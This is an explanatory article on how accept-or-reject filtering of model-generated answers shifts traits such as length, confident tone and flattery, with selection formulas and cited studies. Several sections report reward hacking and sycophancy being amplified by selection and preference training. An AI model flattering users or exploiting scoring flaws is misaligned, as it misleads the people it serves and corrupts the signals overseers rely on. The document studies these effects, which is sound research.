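# What Human Acceptance Filters Select For in Model-Generated Training Data

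## How do accept-or-reject decisions become training data?

A large language model learns to write by predicting the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Its developers then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, mostly prompts paired with good answers, until it behaves like an assistant. People used to write many of those answers by hand. Because that is slow and expensive, developers now often have a model write several answers to each prompt and keep only the better ones for training.

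The generator is the model that writes the candidate answers. An acceptance filter, which can be a person, a group of people or a scoring model, selects the candidates to keep, and these form the accepted set. People who filter answers are called raters, whether they are paid annotators or ordinary users tapping a button. A trait is any measurable property of an answer, such as its word count or frequency of hedging. Raters accept or reject whole answers, so any other traits the accepted answers share enter the training data along with the quality the developer wanted.

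### One cycle

Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, breaks the cycle into five steps. Given the prompt "Why is the sky blue?", the generator might write eight candidates, sampled with enough randomness that they differ. A rater ranks them. The developer adds the top one or few to the accepted set and discards the rest. After repeating this over many prompts, the developer fine-tunes the model on the accepted set exactly as if people had written it. This procedure is usually called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Patel notes that it is attractive because people find it much easier to pick out a good answer than to write one.

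The fine-tuning step minimises this quantity:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\sum_{t}\log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

Here $S$ is the number of accepted answers, $a_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th word of answer $i$, $s_{i,t}$ is everything before that word, including the prompt, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the word. Training lowers the loss by making the words of the accepted answers more probable. The formula includes neither the rejected candidates nor the rater's reason for choosing an answer. If the rater picked an answer for its clear account of scattered light, and the answer also opened with "Great question!", training raises the probability of both.

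### Variants of the filter

Developers use different acceptance rules, and the choice affects which answers become training data. Suppose raters score four candidates for an easy prompt at 7, 6, 5 and 3 out of 7, and four candidates for a hard prompt at 4, 3, 3 and 2. A score threshold of 6 keeps two answers to the easy prompt and none to the hard one. Best-of-n, which keeps only the highest-ranked of n candidates for each prompt, keeps one answer to each, including the hard prompt's 4. A threshold therefore protects quality but shifts the accepted set towards prompts the generator already handles well, while best-of-n preserves the mix of prompts but accepts some weak answers.

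Some pipelines pick the best answer to each prompt but also require a minimum score. In *RubricHub* (2026), several models answer each prompt, and each answer's score is the total weight of the checklist criteria it meets. The highest-scoring answer enters the training set if it clears a threshold. Otherwise, the pipeline drops the prompt.

Raters can also choose between two answers shown side by side, and records of these choices are called preference data. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on training models with human feedback, notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the other one shown. Both answers may be wrong. Many interfaces let raters mark the strength of their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly reduce this to a win or loss before training.

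Human judgement is expensive at scale, so developers often train a reward model, which learns from human judgements to score answers in a person's place. People label a limited number of comparisons, and the reward model then scores as many new candidates as the developer likes. If the raters preferred long answers, the reward model can learn that preference and apply it to prompts no rater saw.

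Ordinary users also supply training signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) turns a heart emoji on a chatbot's reply into a yes-or-no label. It uses the heart because hearts were plentiful enough, easy to interpret and correlated with whether users kept coming back. Other possible signals it mentions are thumbs up or down, the mood of the user's next message, and whether the user returns the next day. These signals take almost no effort to collect, but the user is reacting to a conversation and has no instructions about what to reward. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data when training the ChatGPT update that it withdrew in 2025 for flattering users.

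### FeedME, the plainest case

In 2022, OpenAI used a method very close to the bare cycle. According to its public index of models, the method, called FeedME, was supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model samples that human labellers had rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality. Samples with lower ratings were excluded, and the method used no reinforcement learning. The index listed text-davinci-001, text-davinci-002 and two smaller models as trained this way.

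The raters probably resembled those described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the 2022 paper on InstructGPT by Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, since OpenAI said that the deployed models used the same human feedback data. The researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test and had them rate the overall quality of answers from 1 to 7. When the contractors compared answers, they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The researchers call this quite high, and it is respectable for open-ended writing, but a different contractor would still have made a different choice more than a quarter of the time.

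FeedME is a clear example of a human filter, but the filter's effect is hard to isolate. Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI team's leads, said the samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models (models that have had no fine-tuning). Some samples may therefore have reflected earlier human feedback before any labeller gave them a 7. When users noticed that text-davinci-002 gave oddly narrow answers, they could not tell whether the filter or the models that wrote the samples were responsible. Most had assumed for months that reinforcement learning was the cause, but the model had not gone through any at that stage.

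*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), a smaller project from the same year, documents its filter better. The language model Chinchilla wrote statements meant to win agreement from people with differing opinions, and participants rated them. The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,525 highly rated statements, had it write new ones, collected ratings again and trained on 2,355. The first round of ratings therefore helped shape the statements that participants rated in the second.

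### People and automatic checks in 2025 and 2026

Since then, automatic checks have taken over much of the filtering, especially in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run code against tests. The best-documented example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning model. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones, about 600,000. It judged correctness by fixed rules for some prompts, and for others had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare the answer with a reference solution. DeepSeek also applied an explicit style filter, discarding reasoning that was hard to read because it mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code.

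People still helped prepare other parts of the training data. About 200,000 further examples covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, and human annotators verified the accuracy of outputs. Some of these examples came from the preceding model's data, where a model had written the answers and annotators had checked them, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). People also shaped the starter set used before reinforcement learning. Annotators rewrote raw reasoning in a natural conversational style, a model imitated their rewrites on more data, and people then checked the results. DeepSeek explains that users find first-person reasoning more engaging, but concedes that the style may lead to unwarranted trust. The starter set had only a few thousand examples, compared with 800,000 later ones, but the model that wrote the later candidates had already learned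 from it.

Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B followed much the same recipe, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Newer work has kept this division of labour. For *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots and other physical agents, Tencent sampled four reasoning traces per query. A trace had to reach a correct answer and satisfy a language model that judged its reasoning, and Tencent favoured queries on which the samples agreed. About a million examples passed this step, which involved no human decisions. People had earlier helped to produce a few tens of thousands of traces to teach the model the format.

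Answers that no program can check are harder to filter, and many developers have used a model instead of a human to rate them. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using a language model to score non-reasoning examples for helpfulness and safety, then removing those with low scores. *AM-Thinking-v1* (2025) reports using a reward model to score helpfulness, correctness and coherence. *Apriel-1.5-15b-Thinker* (2025) describes using a model judge alongside tests that execute code.

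A judge model is automatic, but its decisions can depend on how a response is written, whereas a unit test passes curt and chatty solutions alike if they run. *Never Stop Thinking* (Li and Shi, 2026) compared voice agents with and without visible reasoning. The first judge preferred the versions with reasoning for all seven models tested, while a judge from a different model family preferred the versions without it for all seven. When Li and Shi hid the reasoning from the first judge, most of its preference disappeared for six of the seven models. They used the judges for evaluation rather than to filter data, but a judge like the first would have selected for visible reasoning if used as a filter.

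*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested the effects of filtering directly, using an independently trained reward model to pick the training examples for models with known behavioural faults. Selection tended to weaken some of the faults. For instance, it reduced reward hacking, the habit of exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, in 13 of 20 runs. But it systematically strengthened sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy. The researchers conclude that developers should audit this kind of filtering for its effects on a model's conduct, and not assume that it only improves ability.

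It is hard to know how much human filtering the largest American laboratories do. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired the data behind its o3 and o4-mini models. The company says only that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate some of it. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model has had its human preference data fully released along with the collection method.

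### What preference training shares with the cycle

Much of the evidence about raters' tastes comes from preference training, which uses the same judgements differently. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as Ouyang and colleagues carried it out, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt. A ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The reward model $r$ learned to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the other answer $y_l$, by making the following probability as large as possible across all pairs:

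$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The language model then wrote new answers, received scores from the reward model and shifted towards whatever scored well, with a penalty for straying too far from where it began. Direct preference optimization, a later method, leaves out the separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs themselves, so that the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

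Findings about what raters prefer should carry over fairly well to accepted-only data, because the rater's task is much the same. Findings about how much training changes a model carry over less well. Preference training learns from the contrast between two answers, so a trait they share cancels out. Fine-tuning on accepted answers copies everything in them, including traits that the rejected answers share. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes fresh answers after each update, and over many updates these can become unlike any that raters judged. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps in the final stage, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. A single round of accepted-only fine-tuning uses a fixed set of answers that the generator could already write, so its side effects are probably smaller per round, though this is an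 inference from how the training works.

### Why nobody notices the selection

Some filters apply preferences that their developers have written down. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a project on weather-reporting agents, an answer must first earn full marks from an automatic verifier. The developers keep at most two such answers per question, using a written rule that ranks them by fewest execution errors, then fewest turns, then shortest length. Anyone who reads the rule can predict that the accepted answers will be shorter than the eligible ones. A stated preference can still do harm. Li and Shi found that uniformly favoring brevity in rejection-sampling fine-tuning eroded their model's ability to chain several tool calls, a task that takes many steps to do properly. Because they knew about the preference, they could trace the damage to it.

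A human filter leaves no such rule behind. The stored decision is a score of 7, a click or a heart. It does not show whether the rater checked the answer and found it correct or only thought it sounded correct, and the rater may not know either. Written instructions to raters help only partly, because they record what the developer asked for, and raters can also respond to other things.

Reading the accepted answers does not reveal the reasons for the decisions. Somebody liked each one, so a reviewer who samples fifty will find fifty decent answers. Suppose that 40% of all candidates contained a warning about uncertainty, but only 25% of the accepted ones do. The 25% looks reasonable to a reviewer who sees only the accepted answers. The selection differential is the average of a trait in the accepted set minus its average among all candidates, here a drop of 15 percentage points. Calculating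 it requires the rejected candidates as well. A developer who deleted them can estimate the average among all candidates by having the same generator answer the same prompts again, provided that the generator and its sampling settings still exist.

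## Why does choosing the better answers change other traits too?

A filter changes a trait's average whenever candidates with more of the trait pass at a different rate from those with less. The size of the change follows from a short formula that biologists have used since 1970 to describe natural selection. With small adjustments, it also covers best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

### The accept-or-reject case

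Let $z$ be a candidate's value for the trait. It could be a word count, or simply 1 for an answer that sounds confident and 0 for one that hedges. Let $a$ be 1 if the rater accepts the candidate and 0 otherwise, and let $E$ stand for the average over all candidates, so that $E[a]$ is the acceptance rate. To average the trait over the accepted set, add up $z$ for the accepted candidates and divide by how many there are, which comes to $E[az]/E[a]$. Subtracting the average among all candidates gives the selection differential $S$:

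$$S = \frac{E[az]}{E[a]} - E[z] = \frac{E[az]-E[a]\,E[z]}{E[a]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a,z)}{E[a]}$$

The numerator is the covariance of the trait and acceptance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. It is positive if candidates with more of the trait pass more often, negative if they pass less often, and zero if the trait makes no difference to how often they pass.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidates sound confident and 700 hedge. Raters accept 50% of the confident answers, which is 150, and 35% of the hedged ones, which is 245. Of the 395 accepted answers, 38% sound confident. That is 8 percentage points more than among the candidates, even though raters rejected half of the confident answers. The formula gives the same increase. The fraction of candidates that are both confident and accepted is 0.15, so the covariance is 0.15 − 0.395 × 0.30 = 0.0315, and dividing by the acceptance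 rate of 0.395 gives 0.080.

This formula comes from the equation in George Price's *Selection and Covariance* (1970). Price showed that the change in a gene's frequency from one generation to the next equals the covariance between an individual's gene frequency and its number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. Here, acceptance takes the place of offspring. Price also applied the equation outside genetics, to a course that students pass or fail. If students' chances of passing vary with their IQ, and their IQ stays the same during the course, the equation gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who pass.

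Price conceded that the covariance form is no help with the arithmetic, and it is indeed easier to count 150 answers out of 395. The advantage is that it shows what the change depends on. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, splits the covariance into the variance of the trait and the slope of the straight line that best relates acceptance to the trait. For a yes-or-no trait that a share $p$ of candidates have, the variance is $p(1-p)$ and the slope is the gap between the two acceptance rates, $a_1$ with the trait and $a_0$ without it:

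$$S = \frac{p(1-p)\,(a_1-a_0)}{E[a]}$$

A stricter filter can move an unwanted trait much further, even if the gap between the acceptance rates stays the same, because the overall acceptance rate is in the denominator. Suppose the developer asks for higher standards, and raters now accept 20% of the confident answers and 5% of the hedged ones. The gap is still 15 points, but the overall acceptance rate has fallen to 9.5%, and the accepted set is now 63% confident. The shift depends on the ratio of the two rates, which has risen from about 1.4 to 4.

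### What the formula leaves out

In reply to critics who call Price's equation true but uninformative, Gardner says that it defines what selection is and was never meant to predict its course. The same limit applies to a filter, because a covariance measured on one batch of candidates describes that batch, including its chance differences. If there had been only 100 candidates, a gap of 15 points or more would appear in about one batch in six even if raters ignored tone. With 1,000 candidates, chance is very unlikely to explain such a gap. If the developer changes the generator, the prompts or the raters, someone has to measure the covariance again.

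Gardner's full equation has a second term, called transmission, for differences between parents and their offspring. It is zero if the filter passes candidates on unchanged, but it matters when people edit what they accept, as DeepSeek's annotators did with raw reasoning. If an editor softened 20 of the 150 accepted confident answers, selection would raise the confident share by 8 points and editing would then lower it by 5, to 33%. The fine-tuned model may also reproduce the accepted set's proportions imperfectly. That discrepancy is part of the transmission term too, and it becomes more important when developers repeat the cycle.

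The formula measures changes in a trait's average, so it can miss a change in spread. Suppose equal numbers of candidates have 100, 200 and 300 words, and raters accept only the 200-word ones. The average length stays at 200 words and the covariance is zero, but the filter has removed all the variation in length. Applying the formula to each answer's distance from the average length shows the change, since that distance falls from an average of about 67 words to zero.

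Differences between prompts can also produce a covariance. Suppose half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 60% of candidates sound confident and raters accept 80% of all candidates. On hard prompts, 20% sound confident and raters accept 20%. Tone has no effect on acceptance within each kind of prompt, but the confident share still rises from 40% of the candidates to 52% of the accepted set, because most accepted answers come from easy prompts. Biologists have the same problem when they study animals living in groups, and Gardner describes how they split the covariance into a part between groups and a part within them. Best-of-n removes the part between prompts. A score threshold leaves both parts, so a developer who pools all the prompts could mistake the shift towards easy prompts for raters preferring confident answers.

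### Training against a reward

Reinforcement learning has no accepted set, but its effect on a trait takes nearly the same form. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual version, in which training raises the average reward $r$ and a penalty discourages the model from moving away from the base model it started as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

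KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over answers from the new model $\pi$, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer is under $\pi$ than under the base model. It is zero if the two models are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the selection, and the penalty counts less as $\beta$ grows.

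The best possible solution to this problem is already known. It multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by $e^{\beta r}$ and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer with a higher reward therefore gains probability at the expense of the others. From this, Shapira and colleagues derive the change in the average of any trait $z$ on a given prompt:

$$E_{\text{trained}}[z] - E_{\text{base}}[z] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(z,\,e^{\beta r}\big)}{E_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

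This is Price's formula again, with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ in place of acceptance. The average weight replaces the acceptance rate in the denominator, and the covariance is taken over the base model's answers. If selection is weak, the weight is close to $1+\beta r$, so the change is roughly $\beta$ times the covariance of the trait with the reward. Weak selection therefore makes a yes-or-no trait more common if answers with the trait have a higher average reward than answers without it.

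The result describes a perfect optimiser that can set the probabilities freely. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that real training only approximates this, because the reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and the language model cannot represent every distribution.

For a yes-or-no trait at any strength of selection, the change becomes

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{E_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}$$

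where $m_1$ is the average weight of answers with the trait and $m_0$ the average weight of answers without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the trait, as before. It is largest when half of the answers have the trait, and close to zero when nearly all or nearly none do, because selection needs some variety to work on. Shapira and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from it about sycophancy. A base model that sticks to the facts whatever the user believes will almost never agree with a false claim, so training has next to nothing to amplify.

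That protection is limited, because the rest of the formula can grow to make up for a small $p$. Selection multiplies the odds of a trait, the ratio of answers with it to answers without it, by $m_1/m_0$. If $m_1/m_0$ is 1.5, a trait found in 1% of answers rises to about 1.5%, which few people would notice. If it is 100, the same trait rises to about half of all answers. Rarity in the base model therefore protects against weak preferences and mild selection, but much less against a strong preference combined with strong selection.

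### Keeping the best of n

Best-of-n also fits the pattern. For a given answer, let $U$ be the fraction of the generator's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer with $U = 0.9$ is at the 90th percentile. To win, it has to beat $n-1$ independent rivals, which happens with probability $U^{n-1}$. That is its acceptance probability. Since one candidate in $n$ wins, the average acceptance probability is $1/n$, and dividing by $1/n$ is the same as multiplying by $n$:

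$$S = n\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(z,\,U^{n-1}\big)$$

Shapira and colleagues prove this for scores without ties. The result involves no idealised training, so it describes the chosen answers exactly. It also depends only on how the answers rank. If the top answer scored 300 instead of 3, best-of-n would still choose it, but the weight $e^{\beta r}$ would change enormously.

The power $n-1$ concentrates selection on the best answers as $n$ grows. Among four candidates, an answer at the 90th percentile wins 73% of the time and a median answer wins 12.5% of the time. Among 64, an answer at the 90th percentile wins about once in 760 attempts, while one at the 99th percentile wins more than half the time. At large $n$, how often a trait appears in the chosen answers therefore depends on how common it is among the few highest-scoring answers, which can differ from how the trait relates to score on average.

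A trait can therefore rise under mild selection and fall under strong selection. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this happens. As an illustration, suppose that half of the candidates flatter the user and always score 1. Of the rest, 95% are dull and score 0, and 5% are excellent and score 3. Flattering answers score higher on average, at 1 versus 0.15. Choosing the best of 4 candidates raises the share of flattering answers from 50% to 85%, but the share is only 67% with the best of 16 and 20% with the best of 64. This happens because excellent answers outscore flattering ones but are rare. A set of 4 candidates includes an excellent answer less than 10% of the time, compared with about 80% for a set of 64.

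The reverse can also happen. Raters might dislike most flattery but love a rare, skilful kind. With the labels in the example swapped, flattery falls from 50% to 15% at $n=4$, then climbs to 80% at $n=64$. A developer who tests a filter with a few candidates per prompt and then uses many could therefore be wrong about whether it increases or reduces a trait. This is probably not the usual case. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments with real reward models, best-of-n moved sycophancy in the direction that the average scores predicted.

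### How far the trait moves

To get a feel for the sizes involved, assume that scores follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the trait rises in a straight line with the score, apart from random scatter. If the correlation between trait and score is $\rho$, then an answer one standard deviation above average in score is, on average, $\rho$ standard deviations above average in the trait. The trait therefore moves by $\rho$ times the expected score of the winner. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an integral from which that expected score follows:

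$$E[\text{top of } n] = n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\,\phi(x)\,dx$$

Here $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi$ is the fraction of scores below $x$, so the factor $n$ and the power $n-1$ are the same as in the best-of-n formula. The table shows the results for a correlation of 0.3 and two limits on best-of-n that do not depend on the bell curve.

| Candidates per prompt ($n$) | Expected score of the winner (standard deviations) | Shift in the trait at a correlation of 0.3 (standard deviations) | Upper limit on divergence from the base model | Upper limit on win rate against a single answer |
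|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.70 | 3.17 | 98% |

A correlation of 0.3 is modest, since the trait accounts for only 9% of the variation in scores. But if the trait is length, and the candidates' lengths have a standard deviation of 100 words, picking the best of 4, 16 or 64 candidates will still make the accepted answers about 31, 53 or 70 words longer on average. Both this shift and the gain in score grow slowly after the first few candidates. Going from 4 to 64 takes sixteen times as many candidates but only a little more than doubles the shift. Raters who choose inconsistently weaken the correlation, and therefore the shift.

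The straight-line assumption rules out reversals like the one in the flattery example. The figures are a reasonable guide if the trait rises with the score throughout the range, but a poor one if the best answers differ in kind from the good ones.

The limits in the last two columns come from Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Researchers had long used the expression

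$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

as the exact divergence of best-of-n from the base model. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model that gives one of two answers with equal probability, one of which scores higher. However many candidates compete, the worst that can happen is that the better answer always wins, which is a divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The expression, however, keeps growing and has reached 3.17 by $n=64$.

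The bound is nearly exact if the generator rarely writes the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the most likely answer. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the error at $n=64$ is below 0.01. Essays and explanations probably meet that condition, but one-word factual answers do not.

The win rate is also limited. The winner of $n$ candidates can beat a fresh answer at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time, because by symmetry each of the $n+1$ answers is equally likely to be the best.

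The divergence is a poor way to detect a change in a single trait, though developers often use it to judge whether selection has changed the model too much. The share of confident answers can rise from 30% to 38%, as in the first example, with a divergence of less than 0.02, a small fraction of what best-of-4 allows. Two filters could also produce equal divergences, one by favouring correct answers and the other by favouring a pleasant tone. The weights do limit how common a trait can become. No answer can become more than $n$ times as probable, and a trait found in 1% of candidates cannot exceed 4% of the winners at $n=4$. At $n=64$ the limit is 47%, which the trait reaches if a candidate with it wins whenever there is one.

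Findings about reinforcement learning apply to best-of-n more than the difference between the procedures might suggest. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) connects the two through a rule that picks one of $n$ candidates at random but gives higher-scoring ones a better chance. A temperature setting controls how strongly the rule favors higher scores. As the temperature approaches zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n. At a fixed temperature, as the number of candidates grows, it approaches the solution to the problem of maximizing reward with a penalty.

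*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) shows when ordinary best-of-n exactly matches that solution for a single choice. The scores must be most concentrated just below a maximum and become exponentially rarer further below it. For such scores, $U^{n-1}$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, so each answer gets the same weight under both methods. Real scores need not have this distribution, and if they have a long upper tail, the two methods can give rare, outstanding answers quite different weights.

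### Three causes of the same covariance

A covariance between a trait and acceptance does not show what produced it. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in a case where the filter was survival. The study used records from 26 breeding seasons on 3,808 nestlings of the superb fairy-wren, a small Australian bird. About 40% of the young that left the nest died within four weeks, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. That association alone does not show that weight helps a young bird survive.

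To check whether weight itself improved survival, Hajduk and colleagues used a family tree up to 13 generations deep. If it did, genes that make birds heavier should also help them survive. The slope between weight and survival was 0.108 for the birds as measured, but −0.025 for the genetic part, with an uncertainty range from −0.19 to 0.107. That range is wide, so the result is only suggestive. Weight and survival also varied together within seasons and between years, which suggests that outside conditions affected both. In the same way, the difficulty of a prompt can affect both the tone of an answer and whether people accept it.

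Even among answers to the same prompt, raters might accept confident answers more often for three reasons. They may like a confident tone for its own sake. Confident answers may be better, because the generator tends to hedge when it does not know. Or the tone may hide faults, so that raters trying to reject wrong answers miss more of the confident ones.

All three can produce exactly the figures in the first example. Suppose a quarter of the hedged answers are correct, and raters accept 80% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones, so they accept 35% of hedged answers overall. The table shows three ways they could accept 50% of the confident answers.

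| Cause | Confident answers that are correct | Correct confident answers accepted | Wrong confident answers accepted | Wrong answers among the 150 accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters like the tone | 25% | 95% | 35% | 79 |
| The tone accompanies quality | 50% | 80% | 20% | 30 |
| The tone hides faults | 25% | 80% | 40% | 90 |

In every row, the covariance is 0.0315 and 38% of the accepted answers are confident, but the number of wrong confident answers that enter the training data ranges from 30 to 90. If a confident tone accompanies quality, raters are doing their job and the rise in confidence is a by-product. If it hides faults, the raters have no preference for confidence, and telling them to ignore tone may achieve little because they lack a way to spot the errors.

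This by-product may be harmful. A model may pick up the confident wording more easily than the correct content. It could then sound confident on questions where it used to hedge for good reason, which would weaken the link between tone and quality that justified the raters' choices.

A developer with a reliable record of which answers were correct could tell the rows of the table apart by comparing answers that are equally correct. If the tone accompanies quality, the gap in acceptance disappears in this comparison. If the tone hides faults, the gap remains only among wrong answers. If raters like the tone, the gap remains among both correct and wrong answers. Real filters can mix all three, and correctness is only one kind of quality. A confident answer may also be longer or better organised, and raters may be responding to that instead. The same three explanations would then be possible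 for length and organisation.

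## Do people accept answers because they are long or heavily formatted?

People choose the longer of two answers more often than the shorter one, but the preference is usually modest and partly reflects what the extra words contain. Their preference for lists, headings and bold type is weaker, and it shrinks further in analyses that control for length. Language models used as judges show stronger preferences, including some that people do not share, so their results are weak evidence about human filters.

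### From a slight preference to much longer answers

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the improvement from reinforcement learning came from longer answers. It used three datasets. In WebGPT, people compared answers to open-ended questions. Stack took its labels from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. RLCD's developers prompted a model to write better and worse answers and labelled them accordingly, so that dataset involved no human choices. Training lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

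The researchers then sorted the answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within bands, so about 2% of the gain was unrelated to length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where the original answers were already close to the maximum length. The 2% figure is uncertain because few WebGPT answers from before and after training fell into the same band. A run with a heavier penalty for moving away from the original model gave 15%.

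Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only by how close they came to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the original one in 56% of comparisons, compared with 58% for ordinary training. On the other two datasets it did slightly better than ordinary training. The judges were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have favoured length themselves. But length alone cannot explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave longer answers than the length formula did, and those won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspect that the penalty for straying from the original model discouraged padding and so led to more descriptive answers.

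WebGPT's human raters preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs. The scores of the reward model trained on their choices tracked length much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.72 among eight answers to the same prompt. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers with such a reward model would raise length by about 0.74 standard deviations, under the straight-line approximation used earlier for best-of-n.

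The exaggeration seems to arise because length is easy to learn. The reward model was nearly undecided on most training pairs, and its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs by length, the correlation with length disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On Stack, a reward model trained on balanced data still reached 62%, so reward models can learn features other than length from some datasets.

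More recent reward models show the same tendency. Hu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, had GPT-4 answer prompts normally, concisely and in detail, and scored the answers with ten widely used reward models. All ten gave detailed answers the highest average score and concise answers the lowest. They also found that direct preference optimization made answers from TÜLU 2, an open model, about 80 words longer at all three model sizes they examined.

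These experiments all concern preference training. If people filter the answers without a reward model, one round of fine-tuning should pass on only roughly the shift in length already in the accepted set.

### What people choose

Hu and colleagues measured answer lengths in 14 public preference datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They attribute this to human labellers, but several of the datasets can't be used to show that. Two are versions of UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. In the version of Anthropic's dataset they used, the preferred answers had been replaced with ones written by GPT-4.

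Votes from Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site now called Arena, are better evidence about people. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) examined about 50,000 of these comparisons. The preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. If the preferred answers became an accepted set, its selection differential would be about 16 words, or 9% of the average length of all the answers. The gap was larger, both in words and as a percentage, in a separate dataset judged by GPT-4, where preferred answers averaged 325 words and the others 239.

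Very large differences in length matter more. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar comparison shown during ordinary chats. An answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. These raw rates do not separate the effect of length from that of the models' ability. Longer answers also tend to load more slowly, and users favoured slower answers too, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of thought. When Scale AI controlled for length alone, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which often writes at length, fell from first place to fourth. The users had a median age of 31, and 89% had a college degree.

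In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji asked crowd workers, experts and language models to rate deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors could receive better ratings than answers that were too short. A filter with that tendency would lengthen the accepted set and also admit false answers in place of short, correct ones.

### Is a preference for length a bias?

Hu and colleagues argue that length is only a visible sign of what raters respond to. They split an answer's perceived quality into two parts. *Desirability* covers correctness, consistency, freedom from abuse and other qualities that do not depend on length. *Information mass* is the amount of information, which normally grows with length. On this view, a rater who prefers a longer answer because it explains more is not making a mistake.

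They measure information mass by turning prompts $X$ and answers $Z$ into lists of numbers and calculating a conditional entropy:

$$H(Z\mid X)=H(X,Z)-H(X), \qquad H=-\sum_i \lambda_i\log\lambda_i$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is the share of the variation along one independent direction. The entropy is high when the variation spreads over many directions. It measures variety rather than the number of facts or whether a reader wanted them, so calling it information is partly an assumption.

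The main tests of the split used GPT-4 as the judge. With information mass held nearly constant, illogical answers beat ordinary ones 3% of the time, and self-contradictory answers did so 11% of the time. When the researchers varied the level of detail, concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. Repeating an answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the repeated version won 13% of the time. GPT-4 therefore does not prefer longer answers regardless of content, though blatant repetition is easier to notice than ordinary padding.

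Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to compare answers of similar length. The usual benchmark, AlpacaEval, compares every answer with one fixed reference per prompt, and these references average 364 words. For AdapAlpaca, GPT-4 wrote five references per prompt, one in each 200-word band up to 1,000 words. AdapAlpaca compares a 500-word answer with the reference of 400 to 600 words.

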